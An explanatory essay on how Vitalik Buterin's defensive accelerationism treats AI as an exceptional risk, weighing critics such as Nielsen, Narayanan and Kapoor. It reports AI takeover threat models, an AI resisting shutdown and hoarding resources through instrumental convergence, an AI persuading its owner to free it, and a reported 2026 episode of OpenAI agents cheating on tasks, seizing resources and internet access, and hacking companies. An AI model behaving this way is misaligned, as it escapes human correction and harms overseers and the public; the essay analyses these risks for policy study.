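# How the case for treating AI as an exception changed in defensive accelerationist writing, 2023 to 2025

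## The essays and the ideas they assume

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is the view that societies should advance technology quickly while favouring inventions that protect people over ones that help to attack them, and inventions that spread power over ones that concentrate it. Vitalik Buterin named the view and gave its first full statement in *My techno-optimism* (2023). In the same essay he made AI a large exception to his enthusiasm, writing that it might displace humans as the apex species and so called for more caution than any other technology. He has returned to that exception several times since, and the remedies he proposes have changed.

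### Buterin and the manifesto he answered

Buterin came to AI from cryptocurrency. At 19 he created Ethereum, which *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* (Roberts, 2023) described as the world's second most valuable blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single company or government controls it. Keeping it that way is a problem of governance as much as of code, and Buterin had worked on it for about ten years when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran into a version of the same problem. In November 2023 its board, which existed partly to stop the company from doing something catastrophic, tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Buterin thought the attempt made this arrangement look like a failure, because five unaccountable people had acted on secret information and the employees had sided with Altman against them.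 He saw the same flaw in many other plans to save the world, which give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that the group will use it well.

The essay was a reply to *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on 16 October 2023. Andreessen wrote that everything good depends on growth, and that technology is the only lasting source of growth because population and natural resources both run into limits. He argued that markets should direct technology because buyers and sellers hold the relevant knowledge, which no central planner can gather. Borrowing a term from the philosopher Nick Land, he called the combination of markets and technology the "techno-capital machine". He thought this machine feeds on its own output and that people should deliberately speed it up.

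The manifesto presents AI as the best argument for developing technology quickly. Andreessen called it a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes, and he described the deaths that would result from holding it back as "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk", the usual name for threats to humanity's survival, among the slogans of what he considered a sixty-year campaign against technology. He also counted as an enemy the precautionary principle, which tells regulators to hold back a technology until they know it is safe, and blamed it for stunting nuclear power. Andreessen insisted that none of this was political or utopian, but Meyer (2023) argued that it was both in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

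The first two names in the list of "patron saints" at the end of the manifesto are pseudonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, from a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its followers hold that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible because each delay postpones its benefits.

Buterin agreed with a good deal of this. He thought the US drug regulator was far too willing to delay treatments, and cited the slow approval of Covid tests and of vaccines for Covid and malaria. He also pointed to a century of rising life expectancy in which even the two world wars were only dips. But he disagreed with e/acc about the direction of technology. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades of work by engineers, companies and states, driven by public concern about the climate.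 He thought the profit motive alone would not have led technology in those directions. He was also uneasy about the movement's enthusiasm for weapons. Approving of American military technology in general seemed to him to require a bet that the strongest military power would be in the right in most conflicts, now and in the future, though it was easy to approve of while Ukraine was using it to defend itself.

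Three drawings in the essay illustrate the disagreement. Opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. Buterin drew his own view as danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, written two days after the essay came out, read it as a synthesis of ideas that people often take to be in tension.

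### Attack, defence and the "d" in d/acc

The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential". The last term comes from differential technology development, an older idea in the effective altruism movement. According to that idea, the order in which inventions arrive matters, so a society can make itself safer by developing protective ones sooner. Buterin added a stronger emphasis on liberal and democratic government, and an argument that links it to defence.

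The argument depends on the balance between attack and defence. Buterin defines attack broadly as doing things against other people's interests that they feel a need to react to, which includes scams as well as invasions. Some technologies make attacks easier and others make them harder. Making attacks harder reduces death and destruction, which is reason enough to want it, but in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) Buterin stressed the political effect. Small, open communities can survive without a powerful protector when defence is easy, but when it is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest.

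Buterin's main example is Switzerland, which leaves great power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He remarks that many Swiss do not know who their president is. He credits the country's survival partly to clever politics and partly to the mountains, which make invasion difficult while leaving trade open. This is thin evidence, since he chose a country that fits. He contrasts it with the Eurasian steppe, open ground where he sees the opposite of good government, but a few cases cannot show how much the terrain mattered. In the 2025 essay he also qualifies the argument, writing that he wants the Swiss kind of defence rather than the lords and castles of feudal Europe. Castles were very good defensive technology, but lords used them to keep peasants under their control. Defence therefore has to be of a sort that ordinary people can hold for themselves, which is why decentralisation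 is part of the definition.

Clean indoor air is an example of what Buterin has in mind for the present. Filters and better ventilation remove much of the airborne virus people would otherwise breathe in, whichever virus it is, and it is hard to see how anyone would use an air filter to attack. After a windfall in the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021, Buterin put money into this and helped set up Balvi, a fund that pays for open-source work on air quality, vaccines and early detection. He compares the aim to the nineteenth-century waterworks that defeated cholera, and hopes that with enough of this equipment in place, governments would have less reason to impose mandates. In a story he set in 2042, heavy filtering has already lowered transmission so far that a new pandemic dies out when about 60% of people wear masks when warned and stay at home if they test positive.

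Buterin sorts defences into four fields: physical infrastructure, biology, computer security, and information. The last two differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Nobody disputes that a thief who empties a digital wallet is an attacker, but some people may sincerely defend a misleading social media post. The distinction between attack and defence is rough elsewhere too. Nuclear weapons favour attack, while nuclear power, which relies on the same physics, does not. Buterin concedes that some technologies will favour both attack and defence, or shift from one to the other over time.

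By January 2025 others were using the d/acc label for projects that Buterin thought had lost part of the idea, and he responded by describing what remains when each part is missing. Without "defensive", in his view, the result is a decentralised e/acc. It may prevent a worldwide dictatorship, but if attack is easy, the world constantly risks catastrophe, or someone posing as a protector and staying in power permanently. It also has no good answer to the possibility that AIs will disempower humanity as a whole.

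Leaving out "decentralized" produces safety by central control, but the centre can itself be the source of danger. His evidence is Covid. He says that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that compulsory measures led to a political backlash.

The remaining case is defence without "acceleration", meaning an attempt to slow technology or economic growth in general. He objects that delay does harm and is unstable, because unless a totalitarian government enforces the slowdown, whoever finds a deniable way to cheat gets ahead. He allows that restraint has worked in places, such as the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, but he does not think it can work forever. This last objection is in tension with his view of AI, since it applies to any restraint on AI as well.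 If it is right, the soft pause he proposed later in the same essay, a temporary cut of about 90 to 99% in the world's available computing power, would have to buy time for something more durable.

### What an exception has to explain

Buterin's techno-optimism puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to slow a technology. He bases this on history. He counts the printing press, contraception, the telephone and the aeroplane among the inventions that changed societies most, and notes that people opposed many such inventions. These inventions did harm people who depended on the old order, but Buterin wrote that, on balance, the pessimists were always wrong. He adds that pessimism has also done harm, citing the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s, which helped inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India. He also considers slowing even one sector risky, because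 industries depend on each other.

Showing that a technology does damage is not enough to overturn a presumption this strong. In the essay, Buterin calls climate change a major exception to the trend of things getting better, and cites estimates of a hundred million excess deaths by the end of the century. Yet he draws no general lesson against technology from it, because he expects solar power and batteries to repair the damage done by earlier energy sources. In his view, one version of a civilisation's technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it, provided people make the effort. To escape the presumption, a technology has to differ from earlier ones in a way that makes their record a poor guide. Buterin arg
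es that AI differs because it is a new type of mind.

D/acc does not supply a reason to treat AI as an exception. Buterin said the philosophy would apply well even if the fears about AI turned out to be largely unfounded. After going through his four fields of defence, he admitted that he had not yet dealt with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. A reader can accept the case for air filters and secure software and still think AI is an ordinary technology, or share his alarm about AI without trusting decentralised defence.

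The case for treating AI as an exception combines two fears. Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Misuse means harm that people intend or accept when they use AI, whether they are criminals, armies or governments. If a ruler sends robot soldiers over a border and they all follow orders, that is misuse, and better control of the robots would not have helped. Much of the later argument depends on which fear is more serious.

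The remedies introduce two more terms. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It is an obvious thing to regulate because it comes from physical chips, which a government can register and locate. Open weights means the release of a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or modify it. This is a hard case for d/acc because release spreads power, which counts in its favour, but also gives the model to attackers, and the developer cannot recall copies once they are in circulation.

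### The main texts and the people who took up the idea

Buterin developed the AI exception mainly in three essays on his own website:

- *My techno-optimism*, 27 November 2023: should a person who wants technology to go faster treat AI differently, and what should people build instead?
- *d/acc: one year later*, 5 January 2025: what regulation would he support on short timelines, that is, if superintelligence might be only about five years away?
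- *My response to AI 2027*, July 2025: if a hostile superintelligence did appear, as in the AI 2027 scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April, would humanity be bound to lose?

Kokotajlo (2025), the target of the third essay, linked to it on the forum LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and went through it passage by passage in the comments, agreeing with some of it. Buterin has kept writing and speaking on the subject. In May 2026 Andreessen's firm published a conversation with him, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), about systems that offer people safety without taking away their freedom. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, an essay of 28 November, objected to the idea that well-meaning AI companies should race ahead to reach dangerous AI first, though he claimed only "medium confidence"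 in what he wrote.

Other people have taken up the defensive half of the programme. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) announced a scheme for founders building protective technology at Entrepreneur First, a London investor that helps people start companies. Matt Clifford had advised the British government on its AI Safety Institute and helped to lead the negotiations for its 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He credited Buterin's essay and one by Nielsen. He wrote that societies facing a dangerous technology can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating it, or "strengthen the shield", and he thought strengthening the shield had almost no downside. Founders received a stipend for 12 weeks, and the firm could then invest $125,000 for 8% of the company, with a further $125,000 on terms set later. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, directed listeners to the scheme when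 it interviewed Buterin on its podcast. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has a related aim and has sought specialists in "defensive engineering" to design some of its courses.

Clifford's version is narrower than Buterin's. It doesn't require defence to be decentralised, and one of Clifford's questions for founders is what tools governments will need against terrorists with powerful cyber weapons. Clifford assumes that powerful AI is coming and asks what companies could build to make its arrival safer. He mostly doesn't address whether or how anyone should slow AI down. Within d/acc, Buterin has done most of the work on that question.

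## The 2023 argument that AI is a new kind of mind

The reason Buterin gave for treating AI differently takes up only two paragraphs of his 2023 essay. To people who see AI as "just another technology", Buterin replied that it is also a mind, one that is gaining intelligence rapidly and could become "the new apex species on the planet", and that very few past events resemble that. He did not number his steps, but in order they are:

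1. Most technologies, however much they disrupt societies, are tools of a familiar kind.
2. AI is a new type of mind, and its intelligence is growing rapidly.
3. AI has a serious chance of surpassing human mental faculties.
4. A species whose faculties another mind surpasses may lose control of its own future.
5. The good record of past technologies is therefore weak evidence about how AI will turn out.

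The argument that AI is a new kind of mind removes a reason for confidence without showing that AI is dangerous, since AI could be unlike anything before it and still turn out well. Buterin therefore went on to describe how a superior mind might kill everyone or keep people alive as its dependants. He also feared that AI could help dictators, but that fear does not depend on AI being a mind.

### The precedents

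Buterin put AI in a small class with humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing single-celled life, the origin of life itself, and perhaps the Industrial Revolution, when machines overtook people in physical strength. These cases ended very differently. Single-celled organisms still live almost everywhere, and people still own and control the machines that became far stronger than them. Monkeys survived too, but the fate of many of them now depends on what humans do with their forests. This case is the closest to what Buterin fears, though the comparison is imperfect because no monkey designed a human or had the chance to test one first. Four such cases are too few to estimate how often the overtaken side does badly. Buterin claimed only that humanity would be on "much less well-trodden ground".

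The repairs that gave Buterin hope, such as cleaner air, were often slow. London's air was at its dirtiest in the late nineteenth century, and the city still had a deadly smog in 1952. China moved faster. Buterin remembered smog there in 2014 that researchers estimated was shortening lives by more than five years, but by 2020 he often found the air as clean as in many Western cities. In both places, people were still alive and in control when they decided to act. People could not recover this way from a technology whose first failure killed them or took away their power to respond.

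Nielsen described the same pattern as a "governance feedback loop", in which a worse threat produces a stronger response. He pointed out that societies have shown restraint as well as invention, giving up asbestos, CFCs and DDT even though large industries profited from them. That supports Buterin's case a little, because it means that singling out one technology for caution is not new. But Nielsen also worried about "recipes for ruin", technologies that would be trivially easy to make, could threaten civilisation, and would be impossible to govern once people knew how to make them. Such a recipe might be for a germ or a bomb, and the lessons of the past would apply to it no better than to a new kind of mind. A technology can therefore deserve an exception without being a mind, and the more basic question is whether people could recover from a mistake.

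### Extinction

Buterin thought that people could recover from other disasters, but that a superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might leave no survivors, even on Mars. He cited an estimate that climate change could, in the worst case, cut the GDP of the poorest countries by as much as 25%, but wrote that even pessimistic scenarios come nowhere near killing everyone. After a nuclear war or an artificial pandemic, he argued, many islands of civilisation would remain to "pick up the pieces".

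Buterin did not explain why AI should be so much more thorough, but the likely reason is that it would act on purpose. A virus spreads only where its hosts carry it, and fallout goes where the wind blows, so people on a remote island have a fair chance of surviving. An AI cleverer than the survivors could search for them and try another method if the first failed. This is a problem for part of d/acc, because he also recommends self-sufficient settlements on other planets as a form of defence. That distance would help against most disasters on Earth but much less against a hostile AI.

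Buterin used instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate steps, to explain why an AI would turn on people. Suppose a company builds an AI to prove as many mathematical theorems as it can. The AI could prove more with more computers and none if it were switched off, so it has a reason to gather resources and protect itself even though nobody asked it to. That gives it a reason to act against people, who use resources it could use and might switch it off. Buterin thought nobody knew how to prevent this by giving the AI an explicit goal of loving and protecting humans that would hold up in situations it had not been prepared for.

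Each step in this reasoning could fail. Even if resources are useful for nearly any goal, a system would not necessarily fight for them, and one that still needs people might do better by cooperating. Buterin himself called the argument speculative and told readers to be wary of hypotheses with many steps. But he also said that it had survived more than a decade of scrutiny and was therefore worth worrying about "at least a little bit". Surviving that scrutiny is modest support, because for most of that decade no AI was capable enough to test the prediction.

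Some evidence has emerged since. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a retrospective on the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describe swarms of AI agents at OpenAI that coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. They campaign against superintelligence, and their account reflects that. Still, one would expect agents to gather resources without permission if instrumental convergence holds. The further claim that such agents would kill people still rests on argument alone.

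Buterin drew his figures for the size of the risk from two sources. By his summary, machine learning researchers in a 2022 survey gave on average a 5–10% chance that AI would kill everyone, which he compared with a person's chance of dying from an injury or some other non-biological cause. He also reproduced a chart by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Bensinger placed quite a few people above 25%, many of them by rough guesses from their public statements. His chart also covered outcomes "almost as bad" as extinction, so it doesn't show how much of the worry was about extinction itself. Both sources are now mainly of historical interest, as evidence of what informed people believed before and during 2023. Those people had little to base a percentage on if Buterin is right that AI has hardly any precedents.

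### Survival as dependants

Buterin also considered the case in which humanity survives. He had asked people to name a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI in which they would want to live. The most common answer by far was the Culture, an interstellar civilisation in a series of novels by Iain Banks. Its humans live comfortably and on good terms with superintelligent AIs called Minds. Medicine could keep the humans alive indefinitely, but most choose to die after about 400 years.

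Buterin objected that the Minds run everything. Human characters in the novels who do something important usually act as agents of a Mind. He quoted a critic, Gavin Leech, who named Zakalwe as one of the few exceptions, since he can do immoral things that the Minds do not want to do themselves. Leech also listed ways that people in the Culture can still give life some stakes: they can go climbing and order the Mind not to catch them if they fall, delete the backups of their minds so that death is permanent, leave for a less free society, or join the organisation that spreads the Culture's way of life. Buterin asked ChatGPT why the humans have the roles they do when the Minds could manage alone, and found its answers "quite underwhelming". He concluded that people could hardly be more than pets in a world dominated by friendly superintelligence.

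The Minds in the Culture are aligned AIs that are kind and look after people well. A reliable method for making AI kind would therefore remove the threat of extinction but not the threat that the Culture illustrates. This makes the Culture a more awkward case for AI developers than a story about killer robots.

How bad a future run by AI would be depends on how much people value running their own affairs when AI could run them better. Leech suspected that few people need to be needed so badly that they would give up the comforts of such a future. At the end of the essay, Buterin called humans "the brightest star" and argued that they are the only things we know of that sometimes make an earnest effort to care about what is good and change their behaviour because of it. This is a good reason to want humanity to survive, but a weaker reason to want humans in charge, because the Minds in the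 novels also seem to care about what is good.

Nielsen doubted that the loss would be as new as it looks, because people already live under the influence of systems much larger than themselves, as William Whyte described in *The Organization Man*. When someone justifies building advanced AI by asking what happens if China does it first, Nielsen remarked, they have already given up a lot of agency to a superhuman entity. A defender of Buterin could reply that companies and states run on people, who can resign, strike or leak documents, while the Minds could carry on without them. Nielsen also expected technology to produce several kinds of posthuman life, and thought Buterin undervalued that variety.

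A novel is also poor evidence about what will happen. Nielsen wrote of idyllic pictures of future cities and space stations that "just because you can paint it doesn't mean you can live it". Banks gave his humans things to do partly because he was writing for humans. The Culture does help show what people would want from such a future, and Buterin mostly used it for that. He used other arguments to address whether people would really lose control.

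### Whether people could stay in charge

Many science fiction stories have superintelligent machines that take orders from ordinary humans. Buterin's example was *Star Trek*, where human crews command starships with the help of obedient computers. He found this arrangement "incredibly unstable" and could imagine it only as a stage about a decade before the ships run themselves and no longer need wide corridors, artificial gravity or heating.

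One of Buterin's reasons was that the machines might take control themselves. He asked the reader to imagine an adult legally owned by an eight-year-old, and to consider whether the adult could, with enough conversation, persuade the child to sign a document setting the adult free. Buterin said he had not run the experiment, but his instinct was a strong yes.

The analogy assumes that the slave wants to be free. Any adult would, but an AI might not unless instrumental convergence or some accident of training produced that wish. The analogy also gives one child sole authority. Courts and banks protect people from persuasion by requiring several signatures or by refusing to honour a contract that a child has signed. But those protections work because competent adults operate them, and every adult might be like the child when compared with a superintelligence.

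Buterin's other reason was competition, which applies even if AI has no goals of its own. A person giving orders to a superintelligence would be less intelligent and less knowledgeable than the machine. Civilisations in which humans stepped back would therefore outperform those in which humans insisted on deciding. The same could happen inside an economy. If firms that let AI decide do better than firms that wait for a manager, managers will hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason.

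Nielsen thought Buterin had left out some caveats, and gave chess as an example. Chess is very competitive and computers play it vastly better than people do, yet humans are still in control and there is no sign of computers taking over the world championship. He accepted that Buterin's reasoning had "some core truth to it" but thought it applied more narrowly than it seemed to.

Humans keep the chess championship because its rules admit only humans. Spectators want to watch people play, and excluding computers carries no military risk. Chess therefore supports both men's arguments. It shows that people can keep control of an activity in which machines far surpass them, as long as they set the rules and players have little to gain from breaking them. A country could insist on human judges without falling behind its neighbours. It would find it much harder to insist that a soldier approve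 every shot if the enemy's weapons fired without human approval. Buterin's claim that the slide into becoming pets is "an attractor that is very hard to escape" is most convincing where rivals compete with no authority above them.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a rival species. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they argue that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean that AI's effects will be small. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, to be incoherent.

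Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case concerns how slowly new technology takes effect. After researchers invent a new method, someone has to turn it into products, and organisations have to change before the products make much difference. Electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and workforce around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same lag with AI. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

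They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a sepsis prediction tool made by the health software company Epic, which looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. They also compare AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which needed more than two decades of practice and improvement because testing on real roads puts people at risk. If AI in general develops this way, people will have decades to adapt, and a growing share of their work will be controlling AI.

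Someone who shares Buterin's fear can accept nearly all of this evidence. It concerns how soon AI will change the economy, but his 2023 argument sets no date and would still apply if people lost control gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor also do not try to predict what comes after the world they describe, which is the period Buterin worries about. They do not claim that progress will stop there, but they think predicting further is as futile as predicting computers would have been at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They aim to describe the median outcome and do not estimate probabilities, so a person who gives catastrophe a 10% chance could agree with them about the median and still want AI treated as an exception.

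Later events count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, so that faster progress in the laboratory matters little in itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet, and that by July agents were hacking other companies. None of this required hospitals or factories to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was poor containment, which better engineering can fix, but they would find it harder to maintain that slow adoption protects people from these risks.

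*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* offers a different objection, to the word "mind". It compares large models to markets and state bureaucracies, which process information so that large numbers of people can coordinate. In its account, the models depend on text and images that people have already made, and reorganise them in new ways. Buterin could give up the word without much weakening his argument, which depends on AI systems pursuing aims more effectively than people do. The comparison also leaves reason for concern, because a bureaucracy can take decisions away from people without being a mind. It fits an agent that acts on its own for hours less well than it fits a model that answers questions.

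### How Buterin restated the claim

In December 2024, in response to new products from OpenAI and its competitors, Buterin posted a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term usually used for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. By Coinlive's account, he would apply the term to an AI powerful enough to continue civilisation by itself, given a robot body, if all humans suddenly disappeared. He admitted that this would be very hard to measure, but thought it captured the difference many people sense between the AI they are used to, a tool that constantly relies on human input, and AGI, a self-sufficient form of life. He was scared of both AGI and superintelligence, which he defined separately as the point where a human in the loop no longer adds anything to the result. He noted that chess had reached that point only in the past decade.

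In 2023 he had worried that AI would become more intelligent than people, but here he worried that it would stop needing them. Either could happen without the other. A system more intelligent than every human might still depend on people to mine copper and repair power stations. Enough copies of a system no cleverer than a competent engineer might keep the mines and power stations running without human help.

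Independence also better explains why an overtaken species might lose control. An AI that would fail without its human workers has a reason to keep them alive, even if it far surpasses them, and the workers have something to bargain with. Once the AI can manage alone, that reason and the workers' bargaining power disappear. The definition also separates AI from earlier inventions more clearly than the word "mind" did. If people vanished, printing presses and the internet would eventually stop, and so would the markets and bureaucracies to which critics compare large models.

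The self-sufficiency test is impractical because nobody can run it. An AI might also be able to do all the necessary work for years while humans still did most of it, because no one had built enough robots. A government could act too late if it waited for proof of self-sufficiency, or well before anyone was in danger if it acted on ability alone.

At the opening of *d/acc: one year later*, in January 2025, Buterin described his concern as the risk that superintelligent AI, built in the wrong way, could bring disaster or irreversible human disempowerment. This sentence keeps both harms from 2023 but doesn't mention the apex species. Much of the case for treating AI as an exception now depends on irreversibility, which would set AI apart from smog or the hole in the ozone layer, problems people could fix afterwards.

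The phrase about building AI in the wrong way is a more interesting change. In 2023, even a kind superintelligence seemed to leave humans as pets, so there was hardly a right way to build a separate superior mind. A few days after the new essay, Buterin explained the difference in a post that appears in CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks*. He wrote that AI done wrong creates "new forms of independent self-replicating intelligent life", while AI done right is "mecha suits for the human mind". A mecha suit is a robot that a person sits inside and steers, an image that fits his earlier interest in merging humans with AI. He was content with chatbots that make software easier to use, but he worried about agents that run by themselves for long periods and might eventually challenge human control.

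In these versions, Buterin kept the two harms and the idea of a new form of life, and said more exactly what makes it dangerous. But he changed the test for special caution from how intelligent an AI is to how independent it is. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superintelligence are a weaker objection to this version than to the original, but their case for slow adoption is a stronger one, because an AI could not keep an economy going without people until someone had installed it, and the robots it needs, throughout that economy. The new test also puts Buterin at odds with customers, who want AI agents mainly because they can leave them to work alone.

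## What the 2023 essay proposed for superintelligence

The air filters and secure software that Buterin recommended would do little against an AI far smarter than people. Buterin thought somebody would eventually build one unless a world government was powerful enough to find and stop every small group experimenting with graphics chips. Such an AI might think a thousand times faster than a person. At that speed, it would do nearly three years of thinking in the day a security engineer spent studying a break-in. Buterin wrote that no combination of people using tools with their hands could hold its own against it.

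Buterin later admitted that the essay had offered no specific strategy for slowing AI down. Slowing it down would not remove the problem either. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that computers would keep improving until even a laptop could run a superintelligence. Any delay would therefore only give people more time, and they need to know what they would use it for. The essay considered three ways of handling superintelligence: one organisation could build it, many rivals could build it and keep each other in check, or people could gradually merge with it. Buterin favoured merging.

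### A world consortium or a pivotal act

Buterin thought that the plans of many people who worry about AI lead to a minimal world government. One proposal was a "multinational AGI consortium", or MAGIC, in which countries would develop the most advanced AI together. He reasoned that if the consortium created superintelligence, it would have a natural path to governing the world in practice.

Buterin set out the case for centralising AI in the 80,000 Hours interview. If there were only one project and its superintelligence became frightening, somebody could press the kill switch. A single project would also prevent a race in which several countries and large companies each believe that the winner can take over the world, and take bigger and bigger risks to get there first. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that countries might feel less pressure to put AI into their armed forces.

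A milder version is the "pivotal act", in which developers build an AI to do one thing, once, that leaves humans in charge of a safer world. Buterin's example was an AI that completes the whole d/acc programme, burns every chip farm to give humanity a couple more decades, and then disappears. Supporters think such an AI might be easier to build and agree on than one that governs permanently. But an AI that can destroy every chip farm on Earth can also do many other things, and its makers would have to trust it completely until it had finished.

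Buterin's main objection was that people do not trust any particular body with this much power. He had asked his followers whether, if a technology were too dangerous to leave open to everyone, they would rather let one group monopolise it with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everybody. He polled them on three platforms about each of three possible monopolists: a corporation, a government and a multinational body. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

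Each poll was small, but Buterin thought the uniform result across such varied sources made up for it. Nielsen had some sympathy with the conclusion but pointed to a large selection effect. People who follow Buterin tend to want alternatives to state-run currency, so one would expect them to reject centralised solutions. Repeating the poll nine times with the same kind of person does not correct for that. The question also offered a delay that would apply to everyone, which nobody knows how to guarantee, and did not mention the race already under way.

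Near the start of the essay, Buterin worried that these answers meant people had overcorrected and forgotten how much people lose in a decade without a useful technology. Later, he presented the same answers as a fact that anyone trying to regulate AI needs to understand.

In the interview, Buterin made a better argument for the same point, one that does not depend on who follows him online. He said that distrust of authority extends beyond libertarians, since many countries ban American technology partly because they fear American spying. People might accept their own government as a world dictator, but he expected far fewer to accept a major government picked at random, which might be American, Russian or Chinese. The argument is weaker against a consortium of all the rival powers, whose supporters want to share control because of this same distrust.

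Buterin thought licensing schemes met similar resistance because they restrict AI development to fewer people. Even if they made extinction less likely, they might make permanent totalitarian rule more likely. He wondered whether something more drastic would be more popular: agreements to ban research on extremely advanced AI, perhaps with an exception for medicine, and a requirement that developers release the models that remain legal as open source. Developers would then have less to gain from racing, and access would be more equal. He did not say who would enforce the ban. By his own account, only a very powerful world government could stop every small group from developing such AI, so a lasting ban might require the kind of authority he wanted to avoid.

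### Many competing AIs

Opponents of a single global project often prefer "polytheistic AI", in which every country, and perhaps every company and person, has its own AI and none is strong enough to take over. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that this is clearly better than making one central god under any political theory developed before superintelligence, but he doubted that the balance would last.

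His doubts came partly from Ethereum, which depends on such a balance. Computers join the network by running a program called a client, and several teams write competing clients. If one client dominates and has a bug, most of the network can make the same mistake at once. Validators put up a deposit in return for a role in confirming transactions. *Client diversity*, a page on Ethereum's website, describes how such a bug could lead them to follow an invalid version of the ledger and lose as much as 32 ether each.

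The community deliberately worked to prevent this, and the share of Prysm, the leading client, fell from above 70% to under 45%. Buterin stressed that this happened because people saw a danger and coordinated to reduce it, not through an automatic market process. Even then, Prysm's share was well above the 33% that *Client diversity* gives as the ideal limit.

Ethereum's users could correct the imbalance because they could see it coming and install a different program. Buterin argued in 2023 that no force could restore the balance among AIs once they were more powerful than humans, though he later came to think that people could adjust it too. He also noted that many ordinary markets turn out to be natural monopolies. Nielsen agreed, writing that information economies are very often winner-take-all or close to it.

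In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin explained how a small lead could become decisive. If every AI's power grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls further ahead. The worst case is a sudden jump, such as inventing nanotechnology or finding a way to get a hundred times as much compute. Whoever made that breakthrough first could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

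A simple calculation shows the difference. Let *x* be an AI's power, and suppose the leader starts at 1.2 and the follower at 1. If d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, each AI grows in proportion to its power, so *x* = *x*₀e^(*kt*). The same factor multiplies both, so the lead stays at 1.2 to 1. If d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², the percentage growth rate also rises with power, and *x* = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*). With *k* = 1, by *t* = 0.8 the leader reaches 1.2/(1 − 0.96) = 30 and the follower 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the lead has grown to 6 to 1.

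The result is very different again if returns diminish, for example if growth is proportional to the square root of power:

| Growth law, with *k* = 1 | Leader at *t* = 0.8 | Follower at *t* = 0.8 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| d*x*/d*t* = √*x* | 2.24 | 1.96 | 1.14 to 1 |
| d*x*/d*t* = *x* | 2.67 | 2.23 | 1.2 to 1 |
| d*x*/d*t* = *x*² | 30 | 5 | 6 to 1 |

These figures are only illustrative. No single number measures an AI's power, and the last equation cannot hold for long because it makes the leader infinitely powerful at about *t* = 0.83. But they show that Buterin's conclusion depends on how much each gain in ability helps produce the next. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects diminishing returns to intelligence, physical limits on hardware and narrow gaps between competitors. Millidge therefore considers a balance among many AIs more likely than one AI so far ahead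 that nobody else could resist it.

The equations also assume that the two developers learn nothing from each other, but in practice followers copy leaders. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, observed that GPT-3 seemed huge and very expensive in 2020, yet four years later many open models were far better and some had cost relatively little to train. He attributed this to know-how that circulated freely among San Francisco's AI engineers, and expected superintelligence to become cheaper quickly as well. If so, a leader would have to act before the others caught up.

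How quickly the leading AI would have to act depends on whether it can develop an attack before its target develops a defence. *The Polarity Problem* models this with three quantities: the time needed to develop the attack, the time needed to develop the defence, and how far the target lags behind. Suppose that an attack takes six months to develop and the target, three months behind, can start on a defence only when it reaches the attacker's level. The target is safe if it can finish the defence in less than three months. Preparing defences in advance would shorten the time needed to finish them, so d/acc might help to preserve a balance even when one AI is ahead, a possibility that Buterin's growth argument leaves out.

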